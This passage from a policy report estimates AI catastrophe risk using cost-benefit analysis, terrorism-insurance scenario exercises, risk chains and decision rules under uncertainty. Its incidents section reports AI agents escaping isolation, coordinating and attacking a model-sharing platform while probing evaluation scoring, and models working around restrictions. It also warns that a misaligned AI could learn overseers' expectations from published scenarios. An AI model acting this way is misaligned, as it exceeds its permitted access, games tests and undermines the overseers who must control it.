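AI safety spending may still be worthwhile despite the corrected result. A 1 per cent chance of losing 340 million American lives, at $10 million each, is an expected loss of $34 trillion. Ignoring discounting, a $100 billion programme would be worth its cost if it removed 0.3 per cent of the risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending on that scale "straightforward to justify", but his own curve implies that $100 billion would remove about 0.12 per cent of the risk, which is less than the programme needs to break even.

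That figure comes entirely from the assumption that spending a year's GDP, some $29 trillion, would eliminate half of the removable risk. No experiment, survey or past programme supports this assumption. Jones chose a range of 0 to 99 per cent for the same input, which in effect treats its value as unknown. For the simpler calculation, his only argument for an effectiveness of at least 0.01 was that it seemed plausible.

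A guess about the effect of spending $29 trillion is an especially poor guide to what the first $100 billion would do. A sensible government would start with the measures that remove the most risk per dollar, and these would need to be only two and a half times as effective as Jones's curve implies to pass the test. The last trillion would probably do much less than the curve implies, because the supply of researchers to hire and models to test is limited. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* puts all AI investment at about 1 per cent of US GDP, and it is hard to see how a country could usefully spend 16 times that on safety.

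Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also pointed out that it is less clear what the investment would consist of than it was for Covid. Many proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies develop AI, so their main drawback would be slower progress, not spending on research. An agency could at least ask experts how much of the risk a particular measure would remove, as researchers did for a package of safeguards in the survey on AI-enabled epidemics. The answers would still be opinions, but about measures a government could take.

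### What governments spend on asteroids

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. But she doubts that Covid and the value of a statistical life show what people will pay to prevent extinction. Americans who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

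She therefore looked at asteroids, which could also kill everyone but whose odds are much better known. The chance of an impact that could end civilisation is about one in 700,000 a year. The chance of one that causes mass casualties in a smaller area is one in 20,000 a year, and about 2 per cent of those would hit the United States. Together these put the yearly risk to Americans at about 2.4 in a million.

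In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved the risk, at a cost she generously puts at $3 billion. Over ten years that reduces the probability of losing the US population by 12 in a million:

$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million per life

Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, the value of a life after adjusting for ten fewer years of it. Chevalier's estimate is rough, and in one respect too low, because she counts an asteroid that destroys a single American city as if it killed the whole population. Counting only the impacts that could end civilisation raises her estimate to about $1.2 million.

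A more basic difficulty with reading either number as the value Americans place on a life is that the price people pay for something shows only the least it is worth to them. A person who buys a loaf of bread for $3 might have been willing to pay $10. Similarly, NASA could save lives for $0.75 million each, which shows that the government values a life at that much or more. The figure would also be an upper limit only if Congress had refused to buy further protection at the same price. Chevalier assumes constant returns, so that each extra dollar would have bought as much safety as the last, and she acknowledges that the implied value is higher if returns diminish.

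Congress seems to have refused to spend much on asteroid defence. In 2005 it told NASA to find at least 90 per cent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first gave the project hardly any money. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence, so voters were not the obstacle, at least by then. Governments outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing on asteroid defence.

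This is good evidence about politics, because a government that underfunds protection against a risk with known odds and a tested remedy is unlikely to spend several per cent of GDP on a risk without known odds or a tested remedy. Countries are also more tempted to free-ride on AI safety, since a country that ignores it may get ahead of the others, while no country gains by ignoring asteroids. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that the US government had maintained its planetary-defence budget for 2026 while cutting its spending on AI risk. Climate change is a partial counterexample, because by Lashkari's figures the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on limiting it.

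But low spending is poor evidence about the right value of a life. Chevalier allows that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths it involves. They may also find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or expect other countries to pay. Only the first explanation would justify using a lower value in a cost-benefit analysis. The same caution applies to the Covid yardstick, which is also based on what a country did rather than what it should have done.

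### The case without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments now approve. Many people who want governments to spend more on preventing extinction appeal instead to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that if the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for even a tiny reduction in risk, which voters would never accept.

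Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, about five-ninths of the world's population, and assume that the package lowers the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The package would then save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

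These values for life and time are cautious, and the package would need to lower the risk by only 0.06 percentage points to break even. The estimate of its effectiveness is again the weak input. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure by asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the ways the world might be, given what we know. They find this plausible, and readers can only use their own judgement to assess it.

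They have a better argument for pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. Pandemics like Covid have happened about once a century, so this would cut the risk by a fifth. The record of past outbreaks is therefore enough to justify the cost of the measures, without counting any protection against worse pandemics.

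AI has no equivalent. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3 per cent of the costs they itemise, so the package as a whole could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. By the same arithmetic, the AI spending would have to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000 to pass on its own. That is a tiny share of the risk if the risk is anywhere near the 10 per cent over a century that they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, but a much larger share if the sceptical forecasters are right.

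### Counting the benefits of AI

Jones's 2025 model assumes that companies will develop AI. A government considering slowing or stopping them also has to count what people would lose. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth.

In a simple version, which Lashkari summarises, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. People should stop using AI when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, because 1 per cent of the first then equals 10 per cent of the second. Lashkari puts the value of a year of life today at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption.

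The ratio rises as people get richer, at a speed that depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the ratio rises by 0.1 a year and takes forty years to go from six to ten. By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. If extra income loses its value faster, Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls to 2 per cent or less, because people who already live well gain little from buying more and need to be alive to enjoy what they have.

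If AI also cures diseases and halves mortality, people should accept a risk of about 25 per cent of dying from it, even when extra income loses its value quickly. Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to mind dying of AI more than dying of cancer, so a large reduction in the risk from disease can be worth a large increase in the risk from AI.

This matters for any rule that would delay AI. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would lead to 1.5 million additional deaths, equal to 0.44 per cent of the population. The pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.44 percentage points to save more American lives than were lost to the delay. Counting years of life would lower this figure, because most people who die in a given year are old. Assuming, more realistically,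 that new treatments take time to reach patients would also lower it.

Safety work need not delay AI if it uses resources that would otherwise serve present customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between developing more capable models, making them safer and serving customers. In the model, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during an 18-month burst of progress, or about two months' worth, and the company spends that computing power on safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower. Slowing the development of new models as well would lower it by less than one further percentage point.

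Gan calls these results a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk, not estimates. In that scenario, giving up two months of AI services removes a third or more of the risk, while Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

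## Estimating AI losses from scenarios, as terrorism insurers do

Jones could treat an AI catastrophe as the death of everyone, so he knew how large the harm would be. Smaller AI disasters, such as an attack that shuts down cloud computing for a week, could cost almost any amount, and analysts have no past losses to base an estimate on. Insurers had a similar problem with terrorism after 2001. Every year the US Treasury has them estimate what they would lose in an attack that has never happened, and some researchers want the Treasury to do the same for AI.

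### The Treasury's imaginary attacks

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies. The attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from new policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer the cover again, and the government shares the largest losses with them.

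Suppose an insurer collects $500 million a year in premiums from the kinds of policy the programme covers and loses $300 million in an attack. Its deductible is 20 per cent of those premiums, so it pays the first $100 million. The government pays 80 per cent of the other $200 million, which leaves the insurer with $140 million. The Treasury can then recover its $160 million through surcharges on commercial policies. Insurers and the government together pay at most $100 billion a year. Recamara (2026) notes in *TRIA has never paid a claim* that the programme has never paid out, so the Treasury can't use past claims to estimate what it might owe.

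The US Treasury runs an annual survey called the data call, which has been compulsory for most insurers since 2017. Each year, staff at its Federal Insurance Office invent a new attack and describe it in detail. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes an attack in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers have to assume that the buildings nearest the explosion collapse, that 40 per cent of the workers they cover in the blast zone die, and that the last quarter of the cloud services takes a week to return.

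Each insurer identifies which of its customers are in the blast zone or depend on the cloud, and calculates what their policies would pay. It then divides the total among its policyholders, itself, its reinsurers and the Treasury. The insurers estimated that the Ashburn attack would cost $14.6 billion. The Treasury would pay $4.85 billion of that and later collect 140 per cent of its share, or $6.8 billion, from policyholders. For the previous year's scenario, an attack on Newark, the estimate was only $1.5 billion. The Treasury uses these results in a report to Congress on how well the programme works, mainly to show who would pay.

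The $14.6 billion probably overestimates the insured losses from a single attack. About 88 per cent of it comes from the cyberattack, and the Treasury told each insurer to assume an attack on whichever cloud provider would lead to its largest loss. Insurers whose customers rely on different providers therefore estimated losses from different attacks, and the Treasury added those estimates together.

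But the total understates the harm to society. Insurers value a worker's death at what the policy pays, whereas a cost-benefit analysis uses the value of a statistical life. If 500 people died in Ashburn, the analysis would count their deaths as a loss of $5 billion, about three times the $1.6 billion that insurers reported for property damage and workers' compensation combined.

The Treasury doesn't ask insurers how likely the attack is, so the data call supplies *H* in the net-benefit formula but not *p*. That is enough for a break-even analysis. A security rule that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk of the Ashburn attack would pay for itself, on insured losses alone, if the yearly probability of the attack were at least one in 73.

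For cyberattacks, the Federal Insurance Office also uses commercial software that estimates frequencies. The software simulates thousands of possible years, and analysts can use the results to estimate the average yearly loss and the loss that insurers would exceed once in 20 years or once in 1,000. Estimates of the rarest losses depend on assumptions about attackers, because records of cyberattacks don't go back far enough to check them.

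### A data call for AI

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for frontier AI. Officials would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurers would estimate the losses. The government would repeat the exercise every year so that officials and insurers got better at it.

Military planners and think tanks already run war games about AI but rarely produce systematic estimates of the cost. Insurers employ people who make such estimates for a living, and a government can compel insurers to take part. By one estimate, more than 700 companies answered the terrorism data call in 2017. At Lloyd's, the London insurance market, 57 firms joined the 2023 scenario exercises.

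The existing programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. The Treasury estimates that the form for larger insurers takes 90 hours to complete. If 700 companies each spent that long, at $100 an hour, it would cost insurers about $6 million more. An AI version would be cheap even if it cost several times the combined amount.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be much larger than those in the Treasury's attack scenarios, and could trigger one another. But they argue that insurers can reuse much of their existing knowledge, because a cyberattack or biological weapon does similar damage whether or not AI was involved. This is a good answer for attacks by people, but much less convincing for loss of control, where the damage would depend on what the AI system did next, and no insurer has experience of that.

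They also argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. To do this, underwriters would have to estimate probabilities as well as losses. In the terrorism data call, insurers estimate only the loss from whatever attack the Treasury describes, however far-fetched. Losses in one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion, but that figure doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

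The terrorism programme would need changes to cover AI. The law defines terrorism as an act people commit to coerce the public or influence the government, so an AI system acting against its developer's wishes would probably not count. The programme also expires at the end of 2027, and Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, reported in September that Congress had not yet renewed it. Governments are trying a similar approach for banks. The G7 finance ministers have approved exercises that simulate AI cyberattacks on them, according to Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*.

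### Dark speculation

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, had already worked out a version that includes probabilities. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. The purpose of the method is to move catastrophes from the last group into the second before they happen. It works in rounds:

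1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, with the people and AI systems involved, what each of them does, and the points at which someone could have stopped it.
2. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story estimate how often such a catastrophe would happen and what it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they revise their estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, using any new events.
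4. The agency combines all the estimates into a total expected loss.
5. It publishes the story and the new total, and starts another round.

In its simplest form, the model behind this is the expected loss from the start of this report, with an extra term:

Expected yearly loss = Σ (λ × ξ) for observed catastrophes + Σ (λ × ξ) for imagined ones

λ is how many times a year a type of catastrophe happens, and ξ is its average cost. Suppose AI-assisted fraud already costs $1 billion a year, and underwriters judge that an AI cyberattack costing $15 billion will happen once in 50 years and a biological attack costing $2 trillion once in 1,000 years. The two imagined events add $0.3 billion and $2 billion a year, for a total of $3.3 billion. An analyst who counts only what has already happened would estimate $1 billion. Without a formal exercise, an analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking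 of each imagined catastrophe would estimate about $1.6 billion on average.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the risk. But they measure the error against the speculators' own estimate, so the result follows almost automatically from leaving out a positive number. They also assume that the underwriters' mistakes average out to zero. If the underwriters in the example overstated the biological risk tenfold, their total would be $21.3 billion, while the correct figure would still be $3.3 billion. The analyst who ignored every imagined catastrophe would be closer. Underwriters can eventually check their estimates of hurricane losses against a real hurricane, but Carpenter and colleagues concede that there is "no reality check" on a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

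Adding detail to a scenario makes its loss easier to estimate, but it also makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as written. For example, the chance of a cargo jet exploding over one particular street in Ashburn is practically zero. The method averages the estimates from different scenarios of the same type and then adds up the types, so underwriters have to give the frequency of the whole type, such as all biological attacks. If they give the probability of the single scenario instead, the total will be far too low.

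Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent panic, since a sceptical underwriter can give a lurid story a very low probability. This works if the worst stories are that unlikely. But underwriters who dismissed extreme epidemics this way would miss most of the expected deaths.

The agency also has to decide when to stop writing stories. Carpenter and colleagues say it should write another as long as the cost of writing and underwriting it is no more than the value of a better estimate, of any countermeasures that result, and of keeping options open. The countermeasures may well be worth the most. If each story costs $5 million to write and underwrite, and a good countermeasure saves $200 million, the work pays for itself even if only one story in 40 leads to such a countermeasure. That benefit doesn't depend on getting the probabilities right. But terrorists could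 read the published stories, and a misaligned AI system could learn from them which actions its overseers expected, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret.

### From stories to risk models

The reactor analysts' fault trees and event trees covered many paths to a catastrophe, rather than the single path a story describes. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examine how to adapt those trees and several related methods to AI. They want developers to set out every step from a hazard to the harm and estimate the probability of each. Independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with a limit on acceptable risk.

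At present, developers mostly publish measures of what their models can do, such as scores on a virology test. Touzet and colleagues point out that such a score is only an input to a risk estimate. A high score means the model can make one step of an attack easier, but it doesn't measure how many people would try the attack or how many would die.

They also consider Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which the probability of each step can depend on what happened at other steps. This avoids the mistake of treating related failures as independent, and analysts can update the networks after a new test or incident. But the networks require many probabilities. If one step's success depends on five yes-or-no factors, an analyst has to supply 2^5 = 32 for that step alone.

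Experts at the 2026 workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* took WASH-1400 as a model but doubted that its methods would transfer easily to AI, partly because an AI system can fail by giving a wrong answer that looks right. Existing models of cyber risk are also of little help, because they assume that attackers are human and that their abilities change slowly. The experts left open who should build and check AI risk models, and how to tell whether a model is good. One proposal they reviewed gives each risk a broad band instead of a single probability, to avoid false precision.

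### One chain with one measured link

The example below shows how much of such a model is based on data. In it, a novice uses AI to try to start a pandemic. The third range comes from an experiment, and the last is Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for infected laboratory workers. The other ranges are invented.

| Link | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who try each year | Too few known attempts to give a rate | 0.1–10 |
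| Share who get past the AI model's safeguards | Developers' tests | 3–30% |
| Share of those who can do the core laboratory work | Randomised trial | 1.4–13% |
| Share of those who make and release a pathogen that can spread | None | 0.1–10% |
| Chance that a release causes a pandemic | Estimates for laboratory accidents | 5–60% |

The trial, described earlier, involved 153 novices, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Only four people with AI and five without it completed all the core tasks. With so few successes, AI could have multiplied a novice's chances by anything from about 0.2 to 2.8. This makes a fivefold improvement unlikely, at least with models from mid-2025, but a smaller one is still quite possible.

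Multiplying the logarithmic midpoints of the five ranges gives about one pandemic every 140,000 years. If the errors in the five links are independent, the plausible annual probability runs from 1 in 6.6 million to 1 in 3,100, a factor of about 2,100. The hypothetical testing rule for frontier models breaks even at 1 in 10,000, which falls within that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether the rule is worth its cost.

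It does show where better data would help most. Knowing the number of attempts exactly would narrow the overall range from a factor of 2,100 to a factor of 460, while knowing the laboratory success rate exactly would narrow it only to 1,500. Researchers have measured the laboratory step because they can do so safely and ethically, not because it is the most uncertain.

The links may also not be independent. Someone persistent enough to get past the safeguards is probably better at laboratory work than the average volunteer, so multiplying the shares would understate the risk. A regulator would also need a second chain for people who don't use AI, because a rule about AI can remove only the difference in risk between the two.

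### Are the incidents of 2026 precursors?

Because meltdowns are rare, nuclear analysts also study their precursors. Several AI incidents in 2026 could serve as precursors too. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists a series of such disclosures after the July attack.

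These incidents partly fit the definition of a precursor, because safeguards failed but no catastrophe followed. To score them as the NRC does, an analyst would have to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Nobody has an event tree for loss of control that lists those safeguards, so nobody can say whether the chance was one in 100 or one in 100 million.

It is also unclear how much of the outcome was luck. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. If so, they had no reason to do anything worse, and luck did not prevent a catastrophe. A more pessimistic reading is that agents with more dangerous goals could have exploited the same weaknesses. Both readings are plausible, and they imply very different scores.

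Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without a measure of how much the agents were used. Suppose developers report 20 cases in a year in which an agent evaded a restriction. That is one case per 500,000 tasks if their agents carried out 10 million tasks, but one per 50 million if they carried out a billion. If the number of tasks then grows tenfold while the agents stay exactly as safe, developers will have about 200 cases to report the next year, and AI will appear to have become much more dangerous. The NRC avoids this problem because it knows how many reactors are running and requires their owners to report faults.

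The number of cases also depends on how hard developers look. Anthropic found its cases by investigating, and a company that doesn't investigate will have fewer on record. The number also depends on what counts as one event. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one event or 700, just as the three Fukushima meltdowns could be counted as one accident or three. Counting the attack as one event is better for estimating a rate, because the agents influenced one another.

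Because of that influence, a risk model that treats agents as independent is wrong, whatever the true rate of incidents. If each of 700 agents had an independent one in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, the chance of all of them joining would be 1 in 10^2,100. The incidents are better evidence about how safeguards fail together than about how often catastrophes will happen. Developers could make future incidents more informative by reporting how many tasks their agents carried out, how many of those tasks involved internet access, and how many the developers checked.

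### What an insurance price reveals

Insurers could in principle spare regulators much of the work of estimating AI losses. The hope, as with the proposed charges for pathogen research, is that insurers would estimate expected losses honestly because their own money would be at stake. Terrorism insurance shows that insurers can price a risk without a base rate. They earned about $64 billion in premiums for it between 2003 and 2025, not counting insurers that companies own to cover themselves. But the price doesn't reflect the whole risk, because the government covers part of the largest losses and collects surcharges only after an attack.

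Nuclear power has had a similar arrangement for longer. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven estimated that a severe reactor accident could cause $7 billion in damage, but insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million. Today each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeded that amount, the owners of every American power reactor would have to contribute, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to pay for anything beyond that.

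Because of these layers, the premium contains little information about the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year, but an insurer that pays only the first $500 million needs to charge $50,000 a year for that risk. This helps explain why plant owners could expect no discount for fitting filtered vents. Owners pay into the shared fund only after an accident, so these contributions have no price in advance either, but they do give each owner a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

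The market for AI cover is much younger. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) now help insurers price it, according to a LawAI post whose author works for AIUC. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data and standards. It also warns that many customers depend on a few AI developers, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. An insurer can't spread that risk by selling more policies.

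Established insurers, by contrast, have been adding AI exclusions to their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes much of this to missing data on how often AI losses happen and how large they are. It recommends collecting that data and preparing a federal scheme like Price-Anderson for losses that private insurers can't absorb.

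Some proposals would make cover compulsory. Gabriel Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours requiring developers to buy liability insurance over letting them choose their own safety auditors. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer has a reason to be careful about any losses it would have to pay. But if the law required more cover than anyone was willing to sell, it would in effect ban frontier AI without the government having compared the costs and benefits of doing so.

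Insurers could not cover the largest losses. The American Academy of Actuaries estimated that a large chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological attack on New York could cause $778 billion in insured losses, far more than insurers could sustain, according to Insurance Journal's *Actuaries to White House* (2006). A developer with $10 billion of compulsory cover would pay a premium that reflected only one ten-thousandth of the $100 trillion of harm from an attack that killed ten million people.

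Differences between premiums could still be informative. If an insurer charged one developer twice as much as another for the same cover, regulators would have a reason to inspect the first, much as Gryphon could rank pathogens without knowing how often laboratories have accidents. But the difference would mostly reflect ordinary losses, such as fraud and faulty software. It would indicate catastrophic risk only to the extent that developers with more small failures are also more likely to have a very large one.

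## Decision rules for when probabilities are missing

An insurer can estimate what an AI disaster would cost without knowing how likely it is, but a regulator with only that estimate still has to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways to decide. To compare them, suppose a rule requires developers to test frontier AI models before release. The rule costs $2 billion a year and halves the unknown yearly chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage.

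### Break-even analysis and the choice of worst case

The rule pays for itself if half the yearly chance, multiplied by $1 trillion, is at least $2 billion, so it breaks even at a chance of 0.4 per cent a year, or one in 250. The regulator only has to judge whether the true chance is above or below that figure, as with the break-even accident frequency for reactor filters.

If the catastrophe would instead kill all 340 million Americans, the loss at $10 million per death is $3,400 trillion, and the break-even chance drops to about one in 850,000. The rule and its cost haven't changed, so an analyst who is free to choose the worst case can largely determine the result.

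The best protection is to compare each threshold with the chance of the event it was calculated for. Someone who puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at one in 1,000 can't use that figure for the death of every American, which must be much less likely. The larger event still matters, because if one in 3,400 of the $1 trillion catastrophes also killed everyone in the country, the average loss would double and the break-even chance would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent.

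Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, is the best-known advocate of break-even analysis. He thinks it works best when an agency can at least put an upper or lower bound on the benefits. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that agencies set such bounds well. Officials failed to foresee that terrorists would fly jets into buildings or that a tsunami would cause reactor meltdowns. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat a small risk as zero. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed this.

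Farber also warns against asking whether the risk is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. Suppose the regulator is 90 per cent sure that the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. The risk is then probably below the threshold of 0.4 per cent, but its weighted average is 0.59 per cent, so the rule passes.

### Maximin and precaution

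Break-even analysis can't settle the matter if the regulator has no idea on which side of the threshold the chance lies. Maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities at all. The philosopher John Rawls defended it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. He thought it made sense only in unusual situations, and gave three conditions:

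1. The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
2. The chooser cares little about gaining more than maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for regulators. He imagined a choice between option A, which leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imagined disaster would justify any precaution. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops now look like a badly dated example, as does nuclear power, which Jon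 Elster had used in the same way.

Sunstein has several objections to maximin. If a precaution costs almost nothing, maximin's advice is trivial, because everyone would take the precaution anyway. Real disputes are about expensive precautions, which may forfeit large benefits. Precautions can also create uncertain risks of their own. Very strict limits on greenhouse gases, for example, would raise energy prices and could push people into poverty. A country that spent heavily on preventing every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for dangers it knew to be likely. Sunstein still accepts maximin when one option's worst case is far worse than the others' and avoiding that option costs fairly little.

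Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should ignore forecasts of AI catastrophe, Tokson points out that regulators have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise odds. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks uncertainty is itself a reason to do nothing. But Tokson also relies on a survey in which most AI experts reportedly put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. A regulator who believes that figure doesn't need maximin, because 10 per cent spread over a century is about 0.1 per cent a year, some 900 times the break-even chance of one in 850,000.

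The case against maximin for AI rests mainly on Rawls's second condition, that people care little about gains above the minimum maximin secures. People care a great deal about AI's possible benefits, such as new medicines, so a ban fails the condition, though a testing rule that costs $2 billion a year comes close to meeting it. Strict regulation also has bad worst cases, since a country that holds back AI might lack the vaccine it needs in the next pandemic or leave the most powerful models to a less careful rival. Maximin offers little guidance if both options could end in catastrophe, and Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks partly because it does not settle what to do in practice.

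Maximin also ignores reductions in the chance of the worst outcome, a flaw its supporters seldom mention. The invented rule halves the chance of catastrophe but doesn't remove it. The worst outcome is a loss of $1 trillion without the rule, and the same loss plus $2 billion spent on testing with it. Taken literally, maximin therefore favours having no rule. It can support measures that make a catastrophe impossible or less severe, but almost every real AI proposal would only make one less likely.

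A more useful version applies maximin to expected losses. Suppose the evidence shows only that the yearly chance is somewhere between almost zero and 2 per cent. The yearly costs, including expected damage, are:

| | Chance near zero | Chance of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $20 billion |
| Testing rule | $2 billion | $12 billion |

The worst figure is $12 billion with the rule and $20 billion without it, so the regulator should adopt the rule. This test is the same as a break-even analysis that uses the highest plausible probability. Whoever sets the top of the probability range therefore largely decides the result, since the rule would fail the test if the range stopped at 0.3 per cent.

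### Equal probabilities and weighted extremes

A regulator who finds this too pessimistic could treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. But having no reason to think one outcome more likely than another is different from having a reason to think them equally likely. The estimated chance of catastrophe also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. It is 50 per cent if they are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 75 per cent if they are "cyberattack", "pandemic", "loss of control" and "no catastrophe".

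Restricting the chance to a range doesn't solve the problem. If every value between zero and 2 per cent is equally likely, the average is 1 per cent, and the testing rule passes easily. But an analyst who knows nothing could equally give the same weight to each order of magnitude, so that the chance is as likely to lie between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Over a range from one in a million to 2 per cent, this gives an average of 0.2 per cent, and the rule fails.

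Farber prefers a method that economists call α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If the weight on the worst case is *w*, the table above gives a cost of 20*w* billion dollars without the rule and 12*w* + 2(1 − *w*) billion with it. The rule is better whenever *w* is above 20 per cent. A regulator has to identify the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, and decide how pessimistic the government should be. Farber likes that elected officials and the public can understand these choices and argue about them.

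Unlike maximin, this method counts the benefits a precaution might forfeit. Suppose that in the best case AI is harmless and so useful that the delay from testing costs $100 billion a year. With the worst case unchanged, the rule is now better only if the weight on the worst case is above 93 per cent. The method does not determine the right weight, but anyone who uses it to defend the rule has to state how pessimistic they are being.

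Some pessimism may be reasonable. In a classic experiment, people choose between betting on a ball drawn from an urn that is half red and half blue and one drawn from an urn with an unknown mixture. Most prefer the first urn whichever colour they are betting on, which is inconsistent, since red and blue can't both make up less than half of the second urn. Farber replies that outside a laboratory the urn might also contain green balls. When two models of a danger disagree completely, the truth may well be something neither includes.

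Farber's main recommendation for impact analysis is that OMB adapt the structure federal agencies used for uncertainty in environmental impact statements, where they said what information was missing, why it mattered and what credible evidence there was. Agencies would then choose a technique such as α-maxmin and explain the choice. He also suggests that agencies share standard scenarios, as climate researchers do, so that outsiders can compare one rule with another. For AI, this would stop one agency from assuming a $1 trillion catastrophe while another assumed extinction. Phillips-Robins would keep ordinary cost-benefit analysis but require a written justification whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

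### The value of waiting

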